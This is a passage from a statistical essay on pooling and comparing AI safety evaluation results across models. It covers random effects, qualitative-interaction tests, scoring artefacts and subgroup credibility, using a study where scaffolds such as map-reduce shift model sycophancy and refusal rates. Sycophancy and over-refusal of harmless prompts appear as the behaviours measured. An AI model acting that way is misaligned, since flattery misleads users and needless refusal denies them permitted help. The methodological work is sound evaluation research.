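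Agrawal and Mamidi's study has an even clearer example, with tasks as the strata. They tested whether Jev, a model that returns choices instead of text, judges a text differently when it is labeled B instead of A. Label B raised the probability of choosing the text by 3.86 pp for humor, and lowered it by 1.59 pp for helpfulness and 0.54 pp for summaries. All three effects were statistically significant, but the random-effects mean was 0.57 pp, with an interval of –6.60 to 7.75 pp.

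The study measured the bias very precisely on each task, but readers could easily mistake that interval for a failure to measure it. Agrawal and Mamidi report an I² of 99.9% and point out that the effects run in opposite directions. The three effects imply a τ of about 2.9 pp, five times the mean.

### Are AI models draws from a population?

Random-effects models implicitly assume that the studies are a random sample from a hypothetical "superpopulation" (*Causally Interpretable Meta-Mediation Analysis With Missing At Random Mediator and Outcome Data*, 2026). A weaker version of this assumption is that the AI models are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, an evaluator has no reason to expect a larger effect in one than in another.

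This is doubtful for the five models. Someone who saw only their direct safe rates might well have guessed that Opus would fall and Llama would rise. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, Gringras found that higher direct scores went with larger losses under map-reduce (a rank correlation of –0.41, p = 0.0495). Part of that correlation arises because the loss is calculated from the direct score, and because a model near the bottom of the scale has more room to rise.

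Independence is a bigger worry. Developers train on much of the same web text and copy each other's methods, and some models learn from other models' outputs. If the true effects of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then $k$ models tell an evaluator about as much about the mean as this many independent ones:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between models' results (ρ) is 0.3, five models provide as much information as 2.3 independent ones, and an unlimited number would provide only as much as 3.3. Nobody has measured ρ for scaffold effects, so 0.3 is just an illustration. The spread of the results doesn't reveal this correlation, because whatever the models have in common shifts all their results together.

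Model families make this worse, because a study of three GPT models and two Claude models has five effects but perhaps only two independent sources of them. Gringras avoided this by aiming for as diverse a set of developers as possible. That is sensible for finding disagreements, but the set may be more varied than the models people actually use, in which case τ would be too high for that population.

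Samples of AI models are also convenience samples, and Gemini is missing from the five-model table only by accident. One model can change the pooled result a lot. An analyst can check this by leaving out each model in turn, a method that *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026) describes for meta-analysis generally. Without Llama, the random-effects odds ratio for the other four models is 0.84 and τ is 0.36. Without Opus, they are 1.35 and 0.53. So the direction of the average effect depends on which models happened to be in the study.

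It is also unclear what would count as a "new, comparable model". Most new models are successors to existing ones, and the population changes as developers release them and retire the old ones. Opus 4.6's own result may be better evidence about the next Opus than the average of five companies' models, unless the next Opus is trained very differently. Seehra and colleagues similarly warn that doctors can't use a prediction interval for patients who differ from those in the trials.

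The prediction interval and the 56% both assume that the effects are normally distributed across models, and five models are too few to confirm that. Suppose that 80% of models had a log odds ratio of –0.3 and the other 20% had one of +1.2. The mean would be 0 and the standard deviation 0.6, close to the values for the five models. Under the normal assumption, we would estimate that half of all models improve, when only a fifth do.

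τ still describes the spread of these five models' effects well, but as a forecast for other models it is a rough guess whose stated uncertainty is probably too small.

### Multilevel models as a partial remedy

An analyst who knows how the effects are grouped can build that into the model. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which combined studies of sentiment analysis, used three levels:

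$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \xi_j + \zeta_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\xi_j$ is how far study $j$ lies from the overall mean, $\zeta_{ij}$ is how far result $i$ lies from its study's mean, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. For AI models, the groups could be developers or model families instead of studies. Two models from one family would then share a $\xi_j$, so the analysis would no longer treat them as independent.

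Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) gives a larger example in *PACE*, re-examining nine studies of multi-agent methods, in which several copies of a language model debate or combine their answers. These methods use more computing power than a single answer, so it is fairer to compare them with a model given several independent attempts or a matched computing budget. Eight of the studies allowed this comparison, with 474 contrasts in total. The multi-agent method was 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average.

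The contrasts are far from independent because many of the multi-agent systems in a study share one baseline. If that baseline scores high by chance, all the systems compared with it look worse. *PACE* handles this with a three-level REML model and standard errors that allow for correlation within each study. The pooled estimate is –0.195 on the log-odds scale (–0.323 to –0.067), or an odds ratio of about 0.82. The interval has only 6.4 degrees of freedom because the 474 contrasts come from just eight studies.

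The I² between contrasts is 93%, and the prediction interval for a new study is –0.515 to +0.125. This interval supports a more cautious conclusion than the mean alone, because a new study could find multi-agent methods slightly ahead. The multi-agent system was behind by more than 1.96 standard errors in 171 individual contrasts and ahead by that much in 35.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a bootstrap that flips the signs of whole studies and got a p-value of 2/256, or 0.0078. Eight studies have only 256 possible sign patterns, so this is the smallest p-value a two-sided test of this kind can give, however many contrasts each study has.

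The contrasts share baselines and matching conditions, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calls the multilevel estimate exploratory. The model accounts for some of this dependence, but it can't make the sample representative. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi says the pooled estimates describe this chosen set and not the literature as a whole.

The same approach would be hard to apply to the five-model table. With one model from each developer, the data can't separate differences between developers from differences between models. An evaluator would need several models from each of several developers.

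### When the estimator decides the sign

The choice of average can matter even more than it does for the five models. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added steering vectors to the internal activations of four small language models to make them more or less inclined to take risks. They then removed some component of the vector or of the model's activations and measured retention, the share of the original effect that remained. A retention of 1 means the effect was unchanged, and a negative value means it reversed.

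For vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people, two of the pooled retention figures were –0.06 and –0.74 with an unweighted average, which suggests that the effect vanished or reversed. With DerSimonian–Laird random effects, the same two figures were +0.71 and +0.38, which suggests that much of the effect survived.

The cause was a handful of extreme results, including –3.88, –8.85 and –12.54, from one vector on one questionnaire. Retention is calculated by dividing by the vector's original effect, which was close to zero for those answers. The weighted method gives such imprecise ratios little influence, while the unweighted method counts them as much as any other result.

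The weighted figures are more believable here, but weighting solves only part of the problem. The share of an effect that survived is meaningless if there was no effect to begin with, so Kocielnik and colleagues dropped 70 of their 600 results from the main analysis before pooling. They also reported that the two methods disagreed.

### "Meaningless Means"

Data Colada, a blog by three behavioral scientists, makes a much broader objection in a series called "Meaningless Means". It argues that many, perhaps most, meta-analyses in the behavioral sciences are invalid because they include studies that don't properly test the question and average results that aren't comparable. The series criticizes two average effects of "nudging", one of 0.43 standard deviations and one of 8.7%. Nudges range from reminder letters to rearranged cafeterias, so it is unclear what either number is the effect of.

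An earlier Data Colada post discusses what "the" effect size of anchoring could mean. Anchoring is the tendency of people's numerical guesses to move towards an arbitrary starting number. The size of the effect depends on what people are guessing, how much they know about it and how informative the starting number seems.

Gene Glass, who coined the term "meta-analysis", answered this objection before the blog raised it. He accepted that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges, but said this is sensible for someone studying fruit. Rice and colleagues make a broadly similar defense of the fixed-effects average. Defenders of random effects can add that their method estimates the spread of effects as well as the mean.

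The objection applies to some safety evaluations more than others. In the five-model table, every model answered the same prompts through the same scaffold and was scored the same way, so the effects are on a common scale. The objection is stronger against Gringras's overall figure of –7.3 pp, which averages truthfulness, bias, sycophancy and refusals. The complaint about invalid tests may also apply if map-reduce garbled the sycophancy questions, because the responses would then be poor evidence of whether the models flatter their users.

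Glass's reply works only if the reader cares about fruit in general. A policymaker deciding whether to require tests of scaffolded models might care about AI models in general, but a company deploying one model does not. Reporting τ with the mean doesn't fully solve the problem, because τ also depends on which models are included. Adding four more models that behave like Mistral would shrink τ without changing how Opus or Llama behaves.

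## Telling real opposite effects from noise and artefact

A large Q shows that the five models' effects differ, but they could differ only in size. To claim that map-reduce makes some models less sycophantic and others more so, an evaluator needs evidence that at least one true effect is positive and at least one is negative. The evaluator also must check that neither effect comes from the way the software scored the answers.

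### Chance alone splits the signs

If a change has no effect on a model, the estimated effect is as likely to fall above zero as below it. With five such models, all the estimates fall on the same side of zero only 2 times in 32. In about 94% of such studies, some models would therefore appear to improve and others to get worse.

Estimates can differ in sign by chance even when a change has the same small real effect on every model. Suppose a change raises the safe rate of each of five models by 3 percentage points (pp), and the evaluator uses 500 prompts per condition. With safe rates near 50%, each estimated effect has a standard error of 3.2 pp, and at least one of the five estimates would be negative in about 61% of studies.

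In the five-model table, GPT-5.2 (+3.3 pp), Mistral (+1.2) and DeepSeek (–4.2) could all have the same true effect, so the evidence for opposite effects comes from Opus and Llama.

### The Gail–Simon test

Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for qualitative interactions in 1985, with clinical trials in mind. The null hypothesis is that no two true effects have opposite signs. The effects can differ in size as much as they like. The test has four steps:

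1. Divide each model's estimated effect by its standard error.
2. Square the results.
3. Add up the squares of the positive effects and, separately, those of the negative effects.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value that depends on the number of models.

These are the results for the five models' log odds ratios:

| Model | Effect ÷ standard error | Positive sum | Negative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
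| GPT-5.2 | +1.02 | 1.0 | |
| Opus 4.6 | –5.38 | | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –1.42 | | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | +0.40 | 0.2 | |
| Llama 4 | +7.13 | 50.8 | |
| Total | | 52.0 | 30.9 |

The smaller sum is 30.9, which is above the 5% critical value of 6.50 for five models, and the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Using risk differences gives sums of 58.7 and 32.2, which lead to the same conclusion.

The critical value comes from the case in which the null hypothesis is true but hardest to tell apart from a qualitative interaction. One model has a huge effect in one direction, and the other four have none. Each of those four estimates lands on the opposite side half the time, so the smaller sum contains between zero and four squared noise terms. With $k$ models, the p-value is an average over these possibilities:

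$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{k-1} \binom{k-1}{h}\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\; P(\chi^2_h > Q_{\min})$$

Under the ReAct scaffold, DeepSeek gained 6.8 pp on sycophancy and the other four models lost a little. The signs are split, but the two sums are 4.9 and 1.0, and the p-value is about 0.57. These results are not good evidence that ReAct made any of the models more sycophantic.

The calculation treats the two conditions as independent samples, although they share prompts. The map-reduce result still holds, because even in the worst case for the matched prompts, Opus alone contributes 17.4 to the negative sum.

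### The range test, and how little either test detects

The range test uses only the two most extreme models. It is significant if the largest standardized effect is above a cut-off and the smallest is below minus that cut-off. For five models the cut-off is 2.23, and Llama (+7.1) and Opus (–5.4) are both well beyond it in opposite directions. The five models answered the same prompts, so their errors may be related, but a cut-off of 2.33 would allow for any such dependence.

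The range test works well when a single model gets worse, but the Gail–Simon test can do better when several models get moderately worse. For example, three models with standardized effects of –1.8 would add 9.7 to the Gail–Simon test's negative sum, enough to pass its cut-off of 6.50, but none of them would pass the range test's cut-off.

The Gail–Simon test and the range test both need a lot of data because they have to establish two opposite effects instead of one difference. In the invented example of models A and B, one model gains 15 percentage points and the other loses 15. With only two models, the two tests are the same.

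| Prompts per condition | Chance of a significant Q | Chance of a significant Gail–Simon test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 7% |
| 50 | 63% | 24% |
| 100 | 90% | 55% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 89% |

The five-model study would also have been underpowered with fewer prompts. If the true effects equal the observed ones, a repeat with 50 prompts per cell would give a significant result on either test only about one time in five.

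With enough prompts, the tests detect opposite effects too small to matter, such as half a percentage point (pp). An evaluator can avoid this by subtracting a margin from the size of each effect before dividing by the standard error. Gringras considered 2 pp the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision. With that margin, the resulting ratio is –4.8 for Opus and +6.8 for Llama, so both still pass. With a margin of 10 pp, the ratio for Opus is –2.22, which just misses the threshold.

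Applying the margin to the average instead would be a mistake. Gringras tested whether each scaffold's pooled effect was equivalent to zero, which requires the whole 90% interval to lie within 2 pp of zero. Map-reduce just missed this on sycophancy, with an interval of –1.54 to +2.07 pp. With slightly more data it might have passed, even though it moved two models by more than 16 pp.

### Percentage points or odds

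Here are two more invented models.

| Model | Before | After | Risk difference | Odds ratio | Change in unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | 65% | +15 pp | 1.86 | Falls by 30% |
| F | 88% | 96% | +8 pp | 3.27 | Falls by 67% |

Model E benefits more in percentage points, and model F benefits more in odds. The difference between the two effects therefore changes sign with the scale, although both scales are valid. An interaction coefficient in a regression is this kind of difference. A negative coefficient for one model means that its effect is lower than the reference model's on the chosen scale, but the model may still have improved.

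A single model's effect has the same direction on all three scales, so changing the scale can't create or remove a qualitative interaction. This is a good reason to take a reversal more seriously than a difference in effect size.

The direction of a simple average over models can depend on the effect measure. If one model goes from 50% to 40% safe and another from 90% to 97%, the mean risk difference is –1.5 percentage points, a decline in safety, but averaging the log odds ratios gives an odds ratio of 1.55, an improvement.

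The mean of graded scores can also hide opposite changes. Suppose a judge rates harmfulness from 1 to 10, and every response scores 2 before a change. Afterwards, 90% score 1 and 10% score 10. The mean falls from 2.0 to 1.9, which looks like an improvement, but the share of very harmful responses rises from zero to 10%. Evaluators using graded scores should choose the measure before looking at the results.

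### Floors and ceilings

Llama gave safe answers to only 11.0% of the sycophancy prompts when called directly, so it could not have lost 16.8 points as Opus did. Comparing odds ratios avoids this limit, since Opus's odds ratio of 0.49 would take Llama from 11.0% to 5.8%, and Llama's 3.43 would take Opus from 49.0% to 76.7%. But a scaffold may not multiply the odds by the same factor at low and high starting rates.

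Another of Gringras's experiments shows a ceiling effect. It added a chain of review calls that pressed the model to check for misconceptions. On 300 TruthfulQA questions, Llama rose from 69.0% to 87.7% and Opus from 98.3% to 98.7%. Opus had only 1.7 points left to gain, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model responds better to this kind of review.

A floor or ceiling can hide an effect in one direction, though it doesn't reverse a true effect. A model at 99% has almost no room to show a benefit, and the same is true of harm for a model at 1%.

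### When the models' scores draw together

Map-reduce narrows the range of the five models' safe rates from 11.0–49.0% to 29.8–45.8%. If it makes answers more random, that alone could raise some models' safe rates and lower others', and simple algebra gives the expected size of these changes.

Suppose the scaffold replaces a share λ of every model's answers with haphazard ones, which are safe with probability $c$ whichever model gave them. A model that started at $p$ then ends at $(1-\lambda)p + \lambda c$, and its change is

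$$q - p = \lambda\,(c - p)$$

Models that start above $c$ fall, and models that start below it rise. The scaffold does the same thing to all of them.

Gringras's counts of changed answers allow a rough check. Across the five models, 330 of about 836 safe answers became unsafe under map-reduce, and 336 of about 1,637 unsafe answers became safe. If the mechanism alone explained these changes, the two shares would equal $\lambda(1-c)$ and $\lambda c$, which gives $\lambda = 0.60$ and $c = 34\%$.

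| Model | Change predicted by convergence | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | –5.0 pp | +3.3 pp |
| Opus 4.6 | –8.9 pp | –16.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –0.2 pp | –4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | +1.2 pp | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 | +13.9 pp | +18.8 pp |

On this calculation, convergence could account for about half of Opus's fall and three quarters of Llama's rise. It can't account for everything, because the predictions for GPT-5.2 and Opus are each off by about 8 points, more than three standard errors. A mechanism that affects all models the same way also can't change their order, but Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points when called directly and trailed it by 13.6 under map-reduce. Something specific to at least one of these models probably affects the results too.

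Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern even when the condition has no effect. The model with the highest score in a test usually had some good luck, so it tends to score lower next time, and the lowest scorer tends to rise. The size of these shifts depends on how noisy the first scores were. In the five-model table, sampling noise makes up only about 2% of the variance between the direct scores. Regression to the mean would therefore move Opus and Llama by less than half a point even with fresh prompts, and using the same prompts in both conditions reduces it further. But with 20 prompts per condition, noise would make up about a third of the variance, and a model that scored 20 points above the average would fall by about 7 points on a retest with nothing changed.

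Some fairly cheap data would separate these explanations:

- To rule out regression to the mean, an evaluator can split the prompts in half, use one half to measure where each model starts, and use the other half to measure its change.
- Running the direct condition twice would show how many answers change without any scaffold.
- Counts of changed answers for each model would test the convergence account properly, because it predicts the same λ and $c$ for all five.
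- Restoring the answer options on the sycophancy prompts would be the most informative experiment. If lost options are behind the convergence, restoring them should raise Opus's score and lower Llama's.

### Answers the software can't read

Sometimes the scoring software can't find an answer letter in a response to a multiple-choice question. An evaluator can count such an unreadable response as unsafe or drop it. If the safe rate among readable responses is $s$ and a share $f$ of all responses is unreadable, counting the unreadable ones as unsafe gives a safe rate of $(1-f)s$. A scaffold that changes only $f$ will therefore seem to change safety.

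Gringras reports both versions for the multiple-choice benchmarks. These are three of the results:

| Model and scaffold | Unreadable, direct → scaffold | Effect if counted as unsafe | Effect if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, ReAct | 1.0% → 3.4% | –1.6 pp | +0.6 pp |
| Opus, map-reduce | 0.3% → 5.7% | –14.7 pp | –10.7 pp |
| DeepSeek, map-reduce | 3.2% → 1.1% | –23.1 pp | –25.0 pp |

The sign of Gemini's effect depends on how the unreadable responses are counted. Counting them as all safe or all unsafe, in whichever condition they occur, puts the effect anywhere from about –2.7 to +1.7 pp. This evidence therefore doesn't support citing Gemini as a model that ReAct made either safer or less safe.

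Neither counting unreadable answers as failures nor dropping them is always right. Counting them as failures makes sense for a customer whose software needs a letter, because an unreadable answer is no use to that customer. It makes less sense as a measure of how sycophantic or biased a model is. Dropping them is also a problem, because the prompts that produce them may be unusual.

The five-model table counts unreadable answers as unsafe, which could exaggerate Opus's 16.8-point fall on sycophancy. Under map-reduce, Opus gave about 121 unreadable answers across three benchmarks. If they were spread evenly, dropping them would shrink the fall to about 15 points. If all 121 were on sycophancy, which seems unlikely, the fall would be only about 6.5 points and would no longer pass the range test. Llama's rise would stay at 17.9 points or more under any split. A count of unreadable answers for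 each benchmark would show how much of Opus's fall they account for.

### Scoring errors that differ between conditions

A grader can make mistakes and still get the direction of an effect right. Suppose that, in both conditions, it correctly labels a share $a$ of safe responses as safe and wrongly labels a share $b$ of unsafe ones as safe. The measured effect is then $(a-b)$ times the true effect. If $a$ is larger than $b$, the errors shrink the effect but don't change its sign.

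Grader errors that differ between conditions are more dangerous. If 70% of a model's responses are safe in both conditions, but the grader passes 5% of the unsafe responses in one and 20% in the other, safety seems to rise by 4.5 pp. Scaffolds often change the length and style of responses, so error rates could easily differ in this way, and for some models but not others.

Gringras found several problems of this kind. Llama tends to reason at length before answering, so taking the last answer letter in a response instead of the first raised its BBQ score from 76.7% to 93.0%. In a separate test of commercial agent frameworks, the extraction code read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter. One framework produced long responses and another very short ones, so the bug produced a 48 pp gap between them, which fell to 15 pp after a fix. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw responses, after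 many alternative statistical analyses had failed to expose it.

Refusals are harder to score than multiple-choice letters. In one result on how DeepSeek handles borderline requests, scoring with a keyword-based classifier gave a change of –14.2 percentage points, while scoring with a model as judge gave +3.6. An evaluator who finds opposite effects should therefore read some of the responses whose scores changed, especially from the models that moved most.

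### How the study's own figures changed

The study's successive versions show how easily a small effect can change sign. A February 2026 policy brief reported a negative overall map-reduce effect for all six models, but in the October revision the effect is slightly positive for two of them.

| Model | February | October |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | –11.2 pp | –15.5 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | –15.3 pp | –15.1 pp |
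| GPT-5.2 | –10.6 pp | –6.9 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | –3.2 pp | –6.1 pp |
| Llama 4 | –3.3 pp | +0.9 pp |
| Gemini 3 Pro | –2.1 pp | +0.8 pp |

One change was that Gringras replaced the original "sycophancy" items, which turned out to be factual questions about AI, and kept them as a control. The February brief discussed the new items, but its table of models may still have used the old ones, because the six effects in the table average –7.6 pp and the brief's headline effect was –7.3 pp. Llama's gain of 18.8 points on the new items adds about 3.6 points to its overall effect, which would explain most of its shift.

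Gringras also changed how refusals on XSTest/OR-Bench were scored, from keyword detection in an early version to the judge model named in the preregistration. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The brief already mentions the judge, so it is unclear how much of the shift in the table the scoring change explains. On a set of 60 BBQ questions, the multiple-choice safe rate also rose from 83.0% in an earlier version of the paper to 94.3% in October, while the open-ended rate stayed at 99.2%.

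The October revision also dropped Gemini's sycophancy answers, which had shown a gain of 13.0 pp under map-reduce. Without them, the pooled effect on sycophancy fell from +2.5 to +0.4 pp, so the apparent modest benefit across models nearly disappeared.

The new positive signs for Llama and Gemini are weak evidence, because both effects are within sampling noise and depend on XSTest/OR-Bench, where a model can gain by refusing fewer harmless prompts. On the multiple-choice benchmarks alone, Llama lost 1.0 pp and Gemini 1.6 pp. The two large sycophancy effects, for Opus and Llama, are the same in both versions. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the scoring, but it isn't a replication, since both versions report the same experiment.

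## Subgroup analysis: explaining why models differ

Subgroup analysis can help explain why a change affects models differently. It sorts the models by an attribute, such as open or closed weights, and compares the effects in each group. An interaction test checks whether those effects differ by more than noise. For attributes measured on a scale, meta-regression fits a line relating the attribute to the effect. Medical researchers have used all three methods for decades, and they developed strict rules for them after repeated mistakes.

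### Comparing two effects

Under Gringras's multi-agent scaffold, two of the five models changed as follows on the sycophancy prompts. The calculation treats all the samples as independent.

| | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | +4.6 pp | 2.1 | +0.4 to +8.8 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | +3.0 pp | 3.2 | –3.2 to +9.2 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 1.6 pp | 3.8 | –5.9 to +9.1 | 0.68 |

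The scaffold's gains for Llama and GPT-5.2 are nearly the same size. Only Llama's is significant, mainly because its safe rates are near 11%, where there is less sampling noise than at GPT-5.2's rates near 43%. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that the scaffold helps Llama but not GPT-5.2.

The interaction test uses the difference itself:

$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}$$

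Here $z$ is 1.6/3.8, or about 0.4, which is no evidence of a difference. For Opus and Llama under map-reduce, the difference is 35.6 percentage points and $z$ is about 9.

Checking whether the intervals overlap doesn't work either. If two effects have equal standard errors and differ by three standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap even though the difference has p = 0.03.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, tells authors to examine whether effects differ between subgroups and to report the difference with a confidence interval. It cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those 35 used interaction tests.

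### Aspirin and birth signs

The best-known warning about subgroup analysis comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. After a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, against 1,016 of the 8,600 given placebo. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) recounts how the investigators divided the patients by astrological sign to show how unreliable subgroups are. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, there were 150 deaths with aspirin and 147 with placebo, compared with 654 and 869 among everyone else.

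An interaction test would not have caught this. A rough test on the death counts, assuming equal numbers in each arm, gives $z$ = 2.4 and p ≈ 0.02. But that p-value is only meaningful for a comparison chosen without looking at the results, and the investigators combined the two signs with the worst results after looking at all 12. Even if aspirin worked equally well for everyone, choosing the worst two of 12 equal groups would give a $z$ of about 2.1 on average.

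Peto usually advises trusting the overall effect and giving little weight to the results in each subgroup. That is sensible for aspirin, but it would be bad advice for the five-model table, where noise can't explain the differences. Opus's loss and Llama's gain are well established, but explanations of them call for the same caution as subgroup results in medicine.

### Fifteen ways to split five models

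Many characteristics could plausibly explain why models differ, such as developer, size, open or closed weights, reasoning mode, training method and direct safe rate, but there are very few models to compare. Five models can form two groups in 15 ways (2⁴ – 1), five of which put one model against four and ten of which put two against three.

Eight of the 15 splits put Opus and Llama in different groups. If an analyst takes the precision-weighted average of the map-reduce effects within each group and tests the difference between the groups, all eight of these splits are significant at the 5% level, as are two of the other seven. Any attribute that happens to separate Opus from Llama will therefore seem to explain the disagreement.

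One of the ten splits is by the developer's nationality. The average effect is –1.5 pp for DeepSeek and Mistral, and +4.3 pp for the three models from American companies (p ≈ 0.03). Like the birth-sign result, this is poor evidence of a real difference between the groups.

The test goes wrong because it treats thousands of responses as the evidence, but the claim is about kinds of models, and only five models were tested. A random-effects version allows for differences between models in the same group. With the τ of 13.4 pp estimated earlier, the standard error for the nationality split rises from 2.7 to about 12.5 pp, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. A permutation test, which compares the actual split with every other split of the same size, can't give a p-value below 0.1 because there are only ten ways to choose two models from five.

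Attributes also overlap across models. GPT-5.2 is the only one of the five that Gringras describes as a reasoning model and the only one made by OpenAI, so an evaluator can't use this table to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the developer. More data on the same five models would not solve this, but changing one attribute within a model could. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 ran in its non-thinking mode, so running it again with thinking turned on would test reasoning without changing the developer.

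Meta-regression has the same problem with few models. Its equation is

$$\hat\theta_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_i + u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the attribute, $u_i$ is the part of the model's true effect that the attribute doesn't explain, and $\varepsilon_i$ is sampling noise. Take the direct safe rate as $x$ and give the five models equal weight. The slope is –0.80, so a model that starts 10 points higher does about 8 points worse under map-reduce. The line accounts for 79% of the variance between the effects, with p = 0.04.

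This result is weaker than it looks because, as with the earlier correlation between direct scores and losses, the direct rate is part of both quantities. If the map-reduce rates were unrelated to the direct rates, the expected slope would be –1. The interval for the slope is also very wide, from –1.55 to –0.05. Medical reviewers often refuse to run a meta-regression on so little data. *Adherence to prehabilitation in adult surgical patients*, for example, required at least ten studies for each attribute.

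### What makes a subgroup claim credible

ICEMAN is a checklist from medicine for assessing claims that an effect differs between subgroups. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, started from 36 candidate criteria in the literature and had a panel of experts reduce them to five core questions for single trials and eight for meta-analyses. The questions include whether the researchers predicted the direction of the difference in advance, tested few attributes, used a proper interaction test, and had support from earlier evidence or from several trials.

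The accompanying manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, sets thresholds. Testing three or fewer attributes counts in a claim's favor, and testing more than ten counts against it unless the analysis adjusts for the number tested. Chance is a likely explanation when the interaction p-value is between 0.01 and 0.05, and an unlikely one only when it is 0.005 or below. The developers admit that these cut-offs are arbitrary and that they disagreed about them.

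The manual gives examples of weak and stronger claims. An early trial found that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women. The researchers had not predicted this difference and later studies did not confirm it, but many doctors withheld aspirin from women for years. A stronger claim, in which the effect reverses, comes from a trial of tranexamic acid for bleeding after injury. The drug cut the risk of death from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour and by 21% between one and three hours, but seemed to raise it by 44% after that. The interaction p-value was below 0.0001, and the manual rates the claim as moderately credible.

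The manual recommends using the overall effect for every subgroup when a subgroup claim has low credibility, but safety evaluators shouldn't copy that rule. Even if the claim that open-weight models improve is weak, the pooled effect is still wrong for Llama. Unlike a doctor, who can't run a separate trial on each patient, an evaluator can usually test the exact model that a company plans to deploy.

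### The persona-leakage explanation

Gringras offers an explanation for the split on sycophancy. If a map-reduce sub-question mentions the user's politics, values or opinions, the worker answering it may be drawn towards the user's view. Gringras searched 2,483 sets of sub-questions for such mentions, called leaks in this section.

| Model | Prompts with a leak | Change under map-reduce | Safe rate without a leak | Safe rate with a leak |
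|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 58.0% | –4.2 pp | 34.8% | 27.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | –16.8 pp | 46.0% | 18.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 29.8% | +1.2 pp | 35.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | +3.3 pp | 47.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 4 | 25.8% | +18.8 pp | 35.8% | 12.4% |

Models that leaked more did worse. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.90. Gringras reports p = 0.037, but this comes from a large-sample approximation that is unreliable for five models. The exact p-value is 0.083, because ten of the 120 possible orderings of five models give a correlation at least this strong in either direction.

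Some evidence supports this explanation. All five models were safe less often on prompts with a leak. Each additional type of political or personal opinion mentioned was associated with 1.67 times the odds of a sycophantic answer, while mentions of the user's job, location or age made little difference (odds ratio 1.06, p = 0.55). If longer or more detailed sub-questions were the problem, both kinds of mention should have raised the odds.

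But the leak rates don't match the sizes of the effects. Llama and GPT-5.2 leaked about equally often, yet Llama gained 15.5 points more. DeepSeek leaked more than Opus but lost only a quarter as much. Even if leaks fully caused the lower safe rates in the last column, giving Opus Llama's leak rate would raise its map-reduce score only from 32.2% to 39.0%. That increase is less than a fifth of the 35.6-point gap between the two models' effects.

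Here is how the claim does on the main ICEMAN criteria:

| Criterion | Persona leakage |
|---|---|
| Attribute fixed before the condition was applied | No, it comes from the map-reduce output |
| Direction predicted in advance | No, the analysis was exploratory |
| Interaction test | p = 0.037, or 0.083 by the exact test |
| Enough models | No, the manual calls five or fewer "very small" |
| Same pattern within each model | Yes in direction, with gaps from 4.7 to 27.3 pp |
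| Replicated in another study | No |

Under the manual's rules, a claim with two clear failures normally has low credibility at most, so this one is a hypothesis worth testing. Gringras likewise calls the analysis exploratory and the proposed mechanism untested.

### Groups that the condition itself creates

The first failure in that table is the most serious. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes the usual distinction between "proper" subgroups, which depend on characteristics present at the start, and "improper" ones, which depend on events after treatment began. ICEMAN's manual tells users to stop at this point, with a few exceptions such as age and sex.

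Its example is a trial of intensive insulin treatment in intensive care. Insulin seemed to raise mortality among patients who stayed less than three days and lower it among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays. Patients in the control group therefore had to be healthier to leave within three days, so the two short-stay groups were not comparable.

Leaks are similar because they happen only under map-reduce. Gringras compared the same prompts in both conditions and found that the safe rate rose by 4.3 pp on the 1,528 prompts without a leak and fell by 6.2 pp on the 945 with one. A scaffold with no overall effect could produce this pattern, even though it looks like two opposite effects.

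Suppose a model gives 400 safe answers to 1,000 prompts both when asked directly and when run through a map-reduce scaffold. Some map-reduce runs dwell on the user's identity, which makes both a leak and a sycophantic answer more likely, but the leaked words themselves don't affect the answer. Leaks occur in half of the 600 unsafe runs and a quarter of the 400 safe ones. The leak group then has 100 safe answers out of 400 (25%), and the other group has 300 out of 600 (50%). If the direct safe rate is 40% in both groups, the scaffold appears to lower the safe rate by 15 points in the leak group and raise it by 10 points in the other.

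An evaluator could avoid this by sorting the prompts before running anything, for example by whether the user states a political view. A better test would remove the user's opinions from the workers' sub-questions on a random half of the prompts, much as Gringras restored the missing answer options on two other benchmarks.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator who can't explain the differences still needs an estimate for each model. Using the pooled effect for every model ignores the differences, and using each raw estimate takes all the noise at face value. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each estimate towards the average, with noisier estimates moving further:

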